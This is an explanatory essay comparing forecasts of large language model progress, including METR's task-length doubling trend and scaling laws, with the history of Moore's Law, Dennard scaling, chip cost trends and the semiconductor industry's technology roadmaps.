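# Does progress in large language models follow a predictable path like Moore's Law?

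## The question and the terms it needs

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, made this observation in 1965. He revised the interval in 1975, and it has stood at about two years since. The pattern lasted long enough for the chip industry to plan around it. Large language models, such as GPT-5 and Claude, are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text and that can then answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. They are a much newer technology, but they too have improved quickly, and many people expect them to keep improving at a predictable rate.

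In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, gave this expectation a name when it announced on social media that it had found a kind of "Moore's Law for AI agents" (METR, 2025). An agent is a language model that software connects to tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. METR found that the length of task agents could complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes, was doubling about every seven months. AI Digest borrowed the name for an illustrated explainer, *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, and a 2026 article in The Indian Express on METR's chart discussed what it would mean if the curve kept climbing as Moore's had. METR was still publishing measurements in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting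 harder to measure.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 and compares each to an older technology. If progress continues at its recent pace, the parallel is Moore's Law. If it slows, the parallel is antibiotic discovery, and if it accelerates, DNA sequencing. If it stalls, the parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. The report treats all four scenarios as plausible, so using Moore's Law as the model for AI progress requires an argument for choosing it over the other three.

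### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs the network over billions or trillions of tokens, many of them from internet text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The model learns whatever helps it make these predictions, including grammar and arithmetic, without anyone writing in the rules. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues.

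Pretraining produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not yet good at responding the way a user wants. Developers then refine it, and the refinement method that matters most for forecasting is reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces an output, some procedure scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from people's preferences between answers or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, which costs less and is less open to dispute. Suppose a model attempts an equation eight times and gets the correct result three times. The program adjusts the weights to make those three solutions more likely, and after training on many similar problems the model may succeed six times in eight.

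A model also uses computation each time it answers. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained by RL to work through a problem in text before it answers, and each token of that text requires more computation. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without this training immediately answered that it was a sugar cube. A reasoning system listed several candidates, including a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. A developer who wants a better system can therefore use more computation in pretraining, in RL or when the system answers.

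### Four measures, with an example of each

Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text that it did not see in training. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its error is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. For example, if a model gave the three tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its errors would be 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and its loss would be their average, 1.39. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.25 would have a loss of 0.94 and a perplexity of about 2.6.

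Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A developer who runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip, uses about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is a realistic size, since Bengio and colleagues judge that the largest runs up to 2025 had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers long used one called Massive Multitask Language Understanding, which consists of multiple-choice questions on which guessing earns 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44% on it in 2020, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Because the score cannot exceed 100%, it can double from 44% to 88% but cannot double again, however much the models improve.

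Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double, assuming it grows by the same factor in every equal period. A quantity that starts at *N*<sub>0</sub> and has a doubling time *T* reaches *N*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup> after a time *t*. With a doubling time of two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade. With a doubling time of seven months, it more than triples in a year. Doubling time makes sense only for a quantity without a ceiling, so METR chose to measure task length. Its "time horizon" is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time.

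Steady doubling appeals to forecasters because even large errors in measuring current ability shift their predictions relatively little. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the post that accompanied the 2025 announcement, METR pointed out that a tenfold error in its absolute measurements would move the predicted arrival of a capability by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. An error in the doubling time itself matters more, and its effect grows with the length of the forecast. Ten doublings take almost six years at seven months each, but a little over three years at four months each.

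### The argument against the comparison, and its rival

The sceptic's case runs as follows.

(1) Moore's Law gave dependable forecasts.

(2) It did so because chipmakers knew in advance how they would make the next generation of chips.

(3) AI developers do not know which method will bring the next large gain in language models.

(4) So nobody can forecast AI capability as the industry forecast the density of chips.

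The answer depends mostly on (2), a claim about causes, and people who study the chip industry disagree about the causes. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* contrasts two views. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, holds that the trend is inherent in the materials of microelectronics, so people could do little to speed it up or delay it. An author named Brock compares it to a law passed by a legislature, in that the leading firms and institutions agreed to keep it going because it helped them coordinate. Neither view is quite the same as (2). Firms can coordinate on a target without yet knowing how they will meet it.

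Premise (3) is that we do not know the next *new* method, meaning a way of training or using models that raises capability by a route the earlier formulas did not describe. The usual example is the training of reasoning models by RL. Training a larger model in the same way as the last one does not count, because the developer already knows the method. In a 2024 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that AI researchers have a terrible record of predicting how far the current approach will go, what the next step will be and when it will come. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue similarly in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that exponential progress will stop if new breakthroughs stop, so a forecaster who extends METR's line is in effect predicting that breakthroughs will keep arriving.

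The other side argues like this.

(A) The capability of language models has risen along steady trends.

(B) Such trends can hold while nobody knows the next method.

(C) So forecasters can extrapolate them.

Scott Alexander defends (B) in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He grants for the sake of argument that current language models will run out of room to improve, but he thinks extending the current trend may still give the right answer. A new method may arrive soon enough to cause little delay. It would also probably continue from where the old one stopped, at the same speed, because laboratories switch methods when the old one no longer turns extra computation into results. On this view, the trend comes from research and investment as a whole rather than from any one method. Ge and colleagues describe almost the same picture. Each technology follows an S-shaped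 curve, fast at first and then flat, and several such curves multiplied together look like one unbroken exponential. They disagree with Alexander about whether we can count on the next curve arriving.

Neither argument is valid as it stands. Even if (2) is true and Moore's Law was dependable because the method was known in advance, (4) follows only if nothing else can make a trend dependable, which is false if (B) is true. The rival argument also has a gap, because (B) states only that trends *can* continue when the next method is unknown, while (C) needs some reason to think that this one will. The 2026 review of AGI forecasting offers a reason of sorts. It defends extrapolation partly because the approach has worked reasonably well elsewhere, and its example is Moore's Law. Both sides therefore rely on the same precedent. Whether it supports one more than the other depends on why Moore's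 Law held and how much the chipmakers really knew in advance.

### What exactly might be predictable

"AI capability" in (4) and "steady trends" in (A) are vague, which causes much of the disagreement. A forecaster might try to predict at least four things: the inputs to AI development, the loss, overall capability, and the date on which a particular ability appears. Predicting one successfully does not guarantee success with the others.

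Inputs are what developers put in, chiefly money, chips, data and training compute. A typical question about inputs is how many FLOP the largest training run of 2028 will use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the growth of compute as the more tractable part of the forecasting problem, and divides it into better hardware, larger investment in hardware and algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Moore's Law contributes directly to this growth, because denser chips are one reason a dollar buys more computation each year. Someone who doubts any analogy between chips and language models could therefore still use Moore's Law to estimate next year's computing budget.

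The inputs most directly affect a model's loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives this loss from the model's size, training data and training compute. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that such formulas move model-building from trial and error towards engineering, since a developer can work out beforehand the resources needed for a given result. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the regularity is striking but argue that people misread it, because a lower loss means better prediction of the next word, and users care about other things.

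Overall capability is performance averaged over many tasks. Forecasting it means estimating how much better next year's best model will do than this year's across a wide set of benchmarks, or how long a task it will complete. Premise (A) and METR's chart are both about overall capability.

A narrower question is when a model will first do a particular thing reliably. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got the sums right less than 1% of the time, a version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80% right. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect that. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and it could not have been predicted from the smaller ones. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to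 weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any single day.

Separating these four resolves some of the disagreement. Someone can believe that average capability will keep rising at its recent rate and still accept that nobody knows when a model will first run a company or prove a given theorem. Moore's Law likewise forecast the number of components on a chip, not when anyone would invent the spreadsheet or the smartphone. The harder dispute is about overall capability. Sceptics say that the trend depends on discoveries nobody can schedule, and their opponents reply that it has continued so far without anyone scheduling them.

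The following sections begin with the history of chips, on which (1) and (2) depend. They then go from loss to abilities to overall capability to test (A), before turning to (3) and (B), the question of where the next large gain will come from. The conclusions, (4) and (C), come after the record of past AI forecasts.

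## What Moore's Law predicted and why it held

Moore's Law gave dependable forecasts of the number of components on a chip over one long period, so the sceptic's first premise is true only for that quantity and period. Moore changed the forecast after ten years, and other people later attached his name to trends in speed and price that did not last as long.

### The forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In 1965 Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, a chipmaker in California. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) examines how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip. A package costs about the same whether the chip inside has ten components or forty, so extra components make each one cheaper. But each extra component also adds a chance of a defect that ruins the chip, and beyond some point the manufacturer throws away so many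 chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cost per component in 1965 was lowest at 50 components per chip. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much, and 65,000 by 1975.

Moore got the 1975 figure by extending a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's entry *1965*. Over those years, the number of components per chip at which each component cost least had doubled every year. One transistor in 1959, doubled 16 times, gives 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, in 1975. Moore was confident about the short term and called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years. He also checked that such a chip could be built. At the precision manufacturers had already reached, 65,000 components would take up about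 a quarter of a square inch. He thought that raising yields, the share of chips without defects, would require engineering effort but no fundamental research.

The industry reached roughly that number on schedule, partly by making components smaller. Moore's 1965 forecast had not depended on this, as the economist Kenneth Flamm points out in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004). In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore divided the 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into three parts. Chips had grown about 20 times larger, and finer lines fitted about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these account for a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly layouts that wasted less of the surface on wiring and insulation.

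Moore lowered his forecast because he thought that cleverness, the largest of the three sources of growth, was nearly used up and could add at most another factor of four. Over the 16 years, larger chips had contributed 4.3 doublings, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.6. Without cleverness, there would have been 9.3 doublings, or one every 1.7 years. Moore suggested that the new rate might be close to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

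Moore predicted the new pace correctly, but it began sooner than he expected. He had expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to deliver the last gains from clever layout. These memories failed commercially because natural background radiation corrupted their data. The slowdown therefore came almost at once, and chips of the late 1970s had fewer components than he had forecast.

Flamm describes the opposite surprise in the years that followed. The industry then measured its progress by DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. Each new generation held four times as much as the last and arrived about every three years. That is a doubling every 18 months, the source of the popular version of the law. Over the longer run the slower figure was more accurate. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* gives a doubling time of about 24 months over 40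 years.

### A check over fifty years

Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had roughly 2,000 transistors, the switches that make up most of the components on a modern chip. Doubling that count every two years for 50 years means 25 doublings, or a factor of 33.5 million, which gives 67 billion. Nvidia's Hopper, a 2022 processor that many developers have used to train language models, has tens of billions, so the extrapolation is within a small factor of the actual count.

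The result depends heavily on the assumed two-year doubling time. With a doubling time of 18 months, the same calculation gives more than 20 trillion transistors. A forecaster in 1971 would have had only Moore's published rate of one doubling a year and expected about 2 million transistors by 1981, compared with 64,000 at the two-year rate. Moore also selected his data. His 1975 graph has no chips between 1965 and 1968 because, as he explained a few years later, hardly any product of that time had come close to the potential limit. His line describes the most complex chips that manufacturers could sell economically, not the average chip.

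Premise (1) is fair if it means that the number of components on leading chips was easy to forecast for decades after Moore corrected the rate in 1975. It describes the law's first ten years less well, since they ended with Moore making the doubling time twice as long. The premise also does not cover the chips' speed or cost.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For about thirty years smaller transistors were also faster, and people came to think of Moore's Law as a law about speed. The reason lies in a set of rules that Robert Dennard and his co-workers published a year before Moore's revision. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues described how to shrink the type of transistor that microprocessors now use. The designer reduces all its dimensions and its voltages by the same factor, *k*. Three things follow:

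- Each transistor takes up 1/*k*<sup>2</sup> of the area, so *k*<sup>2</sup> times as many fit on the same chip.
- Each can switch *k* times as often.
- Each switch takes 1/*k*<sup>3</sup> of the energy, because that energy is proportional to the capacitance, which falls by *k*, and to the square of the voltage, which falls by *k*<sup>2</sup>.

Multiplying transistor density, speed and energy per switch gives *k*<sup>2</sup> × *k* × 1/*k*<sup>3</sup> = 1, so the heat from each square millimetre does not change. In a typical new generation, *k* is 1.4, so a chip has twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast and needs no better cooling. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. Moore had made the point qualitatively in 1965, noting that smaller dimensions allow higher speed for the same power per unit area.

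The industry never followed Dennard's rules exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues traced microprocessors from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*. Manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then lowered it in step with transistor size. Designers also doubled clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, with every generation, although the rules allowed an increase of only about 1.4 times. As a result, heat per unit of area rose about 30-fold.

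Horowitz and colleagues found that from the 130-nanometre generation onward, in the early 2000s, manufacturers could lower the supply voltage only slowly or not at all, because of leakage. A transistor is supposed to be off below its threshold voltage, but a little current still leaks through, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. The rate of that growth depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor does not change it.

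With the voltage fixed, each switch uses 1/*k* as much energy as before instead of 1/*k*<sup>3</sup>, and a chip that follows the other scaling rules gives off *k*<sup>2</sup> times as much heat, or about double in each generation. Even at a constant clock speed, the heat would rise by 40% per generation. In 2006, *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, by Dennard, Cai and Kumar, projected the effects of further shrinking at a constant voltage. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the halt in clock speeds to 2007, while an article in the magazine Asterisk dates it to 2004.

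Horowitz (2014) found that transistor counts had kept growing at a steady exponential rate, although power had not scaled as planned. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processing units on one chip, since two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less energy. This helps only when a task divides into parts that can run at the same time. Neural-network training divides well, and the peak speed of the graphics processors (GPUs) that developers use for it has doubled about every two years, according to Asterisk. Gains were much smaller after the mid-2000s for programs that do not divide so easily, although chips kept getting denser at the usual rate.

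### The dispute over cost

Moore's 1965 law was about the cheapest way to make a component, so a slowdown in the fall of costs would arguably matter more to it than a slowdown in speed gains. Flamm calculates the cost of a component by dividing the cost of processing a given area of silicon by the number of components in that area. He estimates that in the 1980s and 1990s the processing cost per area stayed roughly constant after allowing for improving yields. A new technology node, or named generation of chip manufacturing, arrived about every three years and halved the area of a component, so the cost per component should have halved every three years, a fall of about 21% a year.

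Actual prices fell faster than Flamm had calculated, and much less evenly. Adjusted for quality, the prices of both memory chips and microprocessors fell by roughly 30% a year between 1974 and 1995. Flamm suspected that the error came from his assumption that chips would double in area with each generation. Memory prices fell by only 12% a year between 1991 and 1995, then by 64% a year over the next three years. Flamm linked the acceleration to changes in the terms of his formula and thought it unlikely to last. Prices never fell as regularly as component counts rose, even in the decades when both trends were strong.

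Asterisk makes the strongest claim about the end of the cost trend, that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 with the 28-nanometre generation. It cites data from the consultancy International Business Strategies, which show the cost rising since then and returning to its level of around 2005 by the 3-nanometre generation. By these figures, Moore's original law ended more than a decade ago, and only buyers for whom cost doesn't matter still benefit from the growth in density.

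Intel's *Press Kit* still defines Moore's Law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which would mean that the cost per transistor nearly halves each time. This definition comes from a company that sells chips and is not evidence about recent costs. Flamm's formula gives a better reason for caution about the 28-nanometre claim. If a new generation doubles density, the cost per transistor rises only if the cost of processing the same area more than doubles. If processing costs rise by 60%, each transistor still gets 20% cheaper. Whether the cost per transistor rises therefore depends on processing costs and yields, which manufacturers rarely publish. Yields also improve with experience, so an estimate from a generation's first year will overstate what its transistors cost later.

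One consultancy's figures are not enough to show whether the cost per transistor has risen or only levelled off, but even a level cost would be a sharp break from a fall of 21% a year. In 2005, predicting that transistors would keep getting cheaper was riskier than predicting that they would keep getting denser. "Moore's Law" thus covers at least three trends. Clock speed stopped rising in the mid-2000s, cost per transistor may have stopped falling around 2011, and density is still growing.

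### Why the component count kept pace

The Computer History Museum calls the 1975 forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy. A firm that expects its rivals to double their component counts in two years has to plan to do the same, and when every firm does so, the forecast comes true. Memory chips show how competition could enforce this. In the early 1980s, American firms tried experimental techniques on 64-kilobit memory chips to prepare for the next generation, and this caused delays. Japanese firms improved their existing designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. Because unit costs fell quickly as production grew, the early firms could undercut the late ones, and by 1983 Japan had three-quarters of the world memory market. Before Japan entered, a delay at a few American firms could have held back the whole generation. Afterwards, firms lost customers if they fell behind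 or tried to move ahead too quickly.

Expectations explain the early years less well. Moore later said he doubted that anybody had been planning a business around his 1975 forecast, yet component counts had been growing exponentially since 1959. So although expectations can keep firms to an existing pace, something else must have set that pace.

In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Lécuyer argues that Moore designed the law as a tool to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could not keep to the schedule alone, because it relied on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the industry's technology roadmaps. Moore, however, said that his 1965 article was an attempt to show the cheapest way of making chips, and that its wider implications surprised him. Both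 accounts could be true if the strategy developed later, around a trend Moore had already observed, which would also explain why the trend is older than the campaign. Lécuyer persuasively explains how so many separate companies kept to the same schedule, but his explanation depends on Intel having had enough influence to hold them to it, which he thinks it had until the mid-2010s.

A third explanation is that costs fall as total production grows, whether or not anyone predicts or plans it. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since applied the same rule, Wright's law, to the cost of many products. If the first unit costs *C*<sub>1</sub>, the cost after *x* units is *C*<sub>1</sub> × *x*<sup>−*b*</sup>, and a fall of 20% per doubling corresponds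 to a *b* of 0.32.

Suppose that total output doubles every year and that each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then halves about every three years, and a graph of cost against time looks like Moore's Law, even though rising output, not the passage of time, lowers the cost. If output starts to take two years to double, the cost takes more than six years to halve. A law that ties cost to total output therefore gives the same forecast as Moore's Law while output grows at a steady rate, but a different forecast when that rate changes.

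Wright's law fits Moore's 1965 argument well, since manufacturers got better yields as they gained experience, and better yields raise the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. But Wright's law is about cost, so it does not explain why density kept doubling after 2011 if, as Asterisk claims, the cost per transistor had stopped falling. Explanations based on competition and strategy seem stronger for that period, because a firm may pay for density to keep customers even when transistors get no cheaper.

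In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth in chip density with the research effort behind it. They found that each doubling came to need many times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their evidence suggests that chip density kept doubling at a steady rate because the industry kept adding researchers, and that growth would have slowed if the research effort had stayed level.

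The industry could afford this because it was growing fast. By Flamm's figures, semiconductor manufacturing grew from 0.09% of American GDP in 1965 to 0.77% in 1997. A forecaster who extended Moore's line over those years was also assuming, perhaps without noticing, that sales would grow enough to pay for the next doubling.

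## How much chipmakers knew in advance

The sceptic's second premise is that Moore's Law was dependable because chipmakers already knew how they would make the next generation of chips. The industry's roadmaps, long-range plans published from 1992, are unusually good evidence on this point. They listed what each coming generation would require and in which year, and later editions also marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet.

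### The people who wrote the roadmaps

American chipmakers began planning together because they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. In 1987 they founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, and the US Defense Department agreed to pay half its cost. *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004), by Spencer and Seidel of SEMATECH, describes the planning that followed. In November 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, brought about 200 people from companies, universities and government to a three-day workshop chaired by Gordon Moore. Eleven working groups, each covering one part of chipmaking, set out what five generations of chips would need, up to 2007.

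Nearly 300 people took part in the 1994 revision, which the association published as the *National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*. Its central assumption was that chips would keep quadrupling in complexity every three years until 2010. Many experts thought this too fast, but the participants could not agree on how much slower progress would be. The coordinating committee therefore kept the past rate as its target and left the working groups to find out what meeting it would involve.

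In 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the plan became the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS). For the 2001 edition, 839 experts volunteered, more than half of them working for chipmakers. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, knew of no other global high-technology industry in which all the major producers coordinated new manufacturing methods in such detail. American law might normally have discouraged this, but a 1980s act gave registered research consortia limited protection from antitrust suits. The ITRS ended with its 2015 edition, and its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), first reported in 2017.

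### How a density target became a list of requirements

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography. A machine shines light through or off a patterned plate, the mask, onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film, the resist. The pattern in the resist then guides the etching of the layer beneath. The ITRS measured progress by the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in the densest part of a memory chip, and named each technology node after it. A table at the front of the 2001 edition gave the half-pitch for every year up to 2007 and then for 2010, 2013 and 2016, and each working group derived its own requirements from that table.

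Chipmakers could work out how precise their future machines would need to be without knowing how to build them. For example, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) set a 2007 target of 25 nanometres for the length of a microprocessor's gates, the electrodes that switch its transistors on and off. The roadmap's lithography group allowed the length to vary by 10% either way, or 2.5 nanometres, and assigned two-thirds of the variance to lithography and one-third to etching. The allowable error in lithography was therefore 2.5 × √(2/3), or 2.0 nanometres, which is the figure in the group's table. The target length for 2016 was 9 nanometres, and the same calculation gives an error of 0.7 nanometres, the width of a few atoms.

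Other groups did similar work for materials and testing. Lines of resist tend to fall over if they are more than three or four times as tall as they are wide, so narrower lines required thinner resist. The film was 300 to 450 nanometres thick in 2001 and had to thin to 140 to 220 by 2007. Inspectors would have to find defects smaller than 40 nanometres, which optical inspection could not detect. The 1992 groups also divided up the cost. They expected processing a square centimetre of wafer to cost $4.00 in 1992 and $3.50 in 2007, and they gave lithography 35% of this. If that share stayed fixed, makers of lithography equipment had $1.40 per square centimetre to work with in 1992 and would have about $1.23 in 2007.

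Suppliers could also work backwards from the dates in the table, which gave the year when chips were to ship in volume. Machines, masks and resist had to be ready one year earlier, and versions for development work two or three years earlier. To sell equipment for the 65-nanometre node of 2007, a company therefore needed a development machine by about 2004 or 2005. Flamm stresses the value of this timing because different companies make lithography machines and resist, and a new machine is useless without a resist to match. The groups also looked for "showstoppers", single missing pieces that would hold up everything else, so that companies and governments could direct research money to them.

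### What the red cells meant

The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors used colours to mark how ready the industry was to meet each requirement. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were improving it, yellow meant that they knew of a solution, and red meant that no manufacturable solution was known. People in the industry called the point where the red cells began the "red brick wall".

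The foreword to the 2001 edition of the ITRS said that most of the red areas lay within five years. The 1999 edition had placed the wall at 2005, six years ahead, but the 2001 edition said the industry might reach it as early as 2003. By the roadmap's own timetable, equipment makers needed development machines for 2003 production by 2001 at the latest, so the industry lacked some of the solutions for a generation on which development should already have started.

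The wall was further off for some requirements than for others. Irei, in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, a study of the published editions, followed the area of a memory cell, the part of a memory chip that stores one bit. In 2001 the red cells for this requirement began at 2013, twelve years ahead. By 2007 researchers had found a solution, a radically different transistor structure, and it was ready for mass production by 2013. Irei thinks that they succeeded "barely in time", and only because the red cells had shown them twelve years earlier that shrinking the old structure would not be enough. Successive editions gave these targets for the 2013 cell:

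| Edition | Planned cell area for 2013 (square micrometres) |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.0041 |
| 2003, 2005 and 2007 | 0.0061 |
| 2009 | 0.0038 |
| 2011 | 0.0031 |
| 2013 | 0.0047 |

If the last figure is close to what manufacturers achieved, the target set in 2001 was 13% too small, although nobody then knew how to reach it. The target set in 2011 was 33% too small, even though it was only two years ahead and the method was known. The 2001 target was close partly by luck, because the targets in the next three editions were 30% too high. Still, in this case knowing the method did not make the forecast more accurate.

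The contributors marked a cell red when they had no reasonable confidence in any of the proposed solutions. They divided red cells into those whose values they expected the industry to reach eventually, perhaps late, and those whose values they thought it would never reach, because engineers would find a way around the requirement or because progress would stop.

The red cells may also overstate what the industry did not know. The first roadmap was partly meant to tell the US government which research was most urgent, and a requirement with no known solution makes a better case for funding. The chip-design researcher Kahng (2002) alternatively defined a "red brick" as something that requires billions of dollars of research. The companies were also competitors, so a firm with a promising method had little reason to tell the others about it. The red cells are better evidence of what the industry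 agreed on than of what its best laboratory knew.

### Three changes of method

The 2001 edition included planned dates for three large changes in how chips were made, and all three eventually happened.

The first concerned the insulator under the gate. For decades manufacturers had made this layer from silicon dioxide and thinned it with each generation, until it was less than 2 nanometres thick. At that thickness electrons leak through by quantum tunnelling, which increases steeply as the layer gets thinner. The remedy was a "high-k" material, which stores more charge at a given thickness. Silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant, *k*, of 3.9, and hafnium oxide has one of around 20. A hafnium oxide layer can therefore be about five times as thick and control the transistor equally well, and far fewer electrons tunnel through it.

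The roadmap's contributors expected the industry to need a replacement for silicon dioxide as an insulator by about 2005, first in low-power chips for portable devices. At a symposium held while they were finishing the edition, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments said that nobody yet knew whether any candidate would be as reliable as silicon dioxide, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (2004). Intel brought a hafnium-based insulator to market in late 2007, about two years later than the contributors had expected, and used it in fast computer processors rather than low-power chips.

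The second change was to the shape of the transistor. In a conventional transistor, the gate lies on top of a flat channel. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around it, which lets the gate shut off the current more completely. The contributors thought manufacturers might adopt this or a similar design by about 2007. Intel was the first to do so in volume, in its 22-nanometre processors, which Irei dates to April 2012. That was about five years late, and in the meantime the industry relied on other improvements to the flat transistor, including high-k insulators.

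Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took much longer. The smallest half-pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is *k*<sub>1</sub> × λ / NA. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. *k*<sub>1</sub>, which is unrelated to the dielectric constant, depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. In air, NA cannot exceed 1. The best machines entering production in 2001 used 193-nanometre light, so they could not print a half-pitch below 0.25 × 193, or about 48 nanometres. The lithography group therefore judged that optical methods could not reach the 45-nanometre node, due in 2010. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which removes that limit for several generations.

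In 1994 the lithography group expected a move away from optical methods but had no preferred replacement. By 2001 the ITRS chart of possible solutions for 45 nanometres included EUV, electron-beam projection, writing without a mask, and three others that had support in only one region. The group thought that EUV or one of its rivals might be ready as early as the 65-nanometre node in 2007. It warned that the industry could not afford to develop all of them and would have to narrow the options. For the 22-nanometre node, due in 2016, one entry in the chart was "Innovative Technology". Doering told the symposium that a commercial EUV system might exist by 2008 or earlier.

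Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production with EUV in 2018 and 2019, about a decade after the planned date. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including glass and air, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The group required the mask to reflect 65 to 67% of the light. If the light bounces ten times on its way to the wafer and loses a third each time, less than 2% arrives. Engineers needed years to build a light source bright enough to make up for the loss.

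Chipmakers kept shrinking their circuits during that decade with the 193-nanometre light that the group had expected to reach its limit. They put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the numerical aperture to 1.35 and lowered the limit to 36 nanometres. After that they split dense patterns across two or more exposures. The roadmap's 2001 chart did not include water immersion, which became the main method by which the industry passed the 45-nanometre node. The method it did list came too late for several generations.

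The same thing had happened before. In 1987, SEMATECH's planners considered X-rays for the 0.35-micrometre generation. The industry didn't decide to extend an existing optical method instead until 1994, a year before that generation was due. Doering recalled that when he joined Texas Instruments, engineers expected optical lithography to fail at about 1 micrometre. By 2001 it was printing features a tenth of that size. Experts repeatedly underestimated how far they could extend optical lithography, and they also underestimated how long its replacement, EUV, would take.

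### Forecasts that failed

The roadmaps soon proved wrong about the speed of progress. The 1994 edition projected a new generation every three years, with 0.25 micrometres in 1998 and 0.13 in 2004. The 0.25-micrometre generation arrived a year early, and 0.13 micrometres was in production by the 2001 edition, three years ahead of schedule. Doering attributed the faster cycle to competition, and thought the roadmap might have contributed by giving each firm a date to beat. The 2001 edition projected a return to three-year intervals.

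Node names make later comparisons unreliable. By Irei's dates, Intel sold 22-nanometre processors four years before the ITRS date for a 22-nanometre half-pitch, but by then the commercial name no longer described the half-pitch. The memory-cell areas above are more reliable because they are physical measurements.

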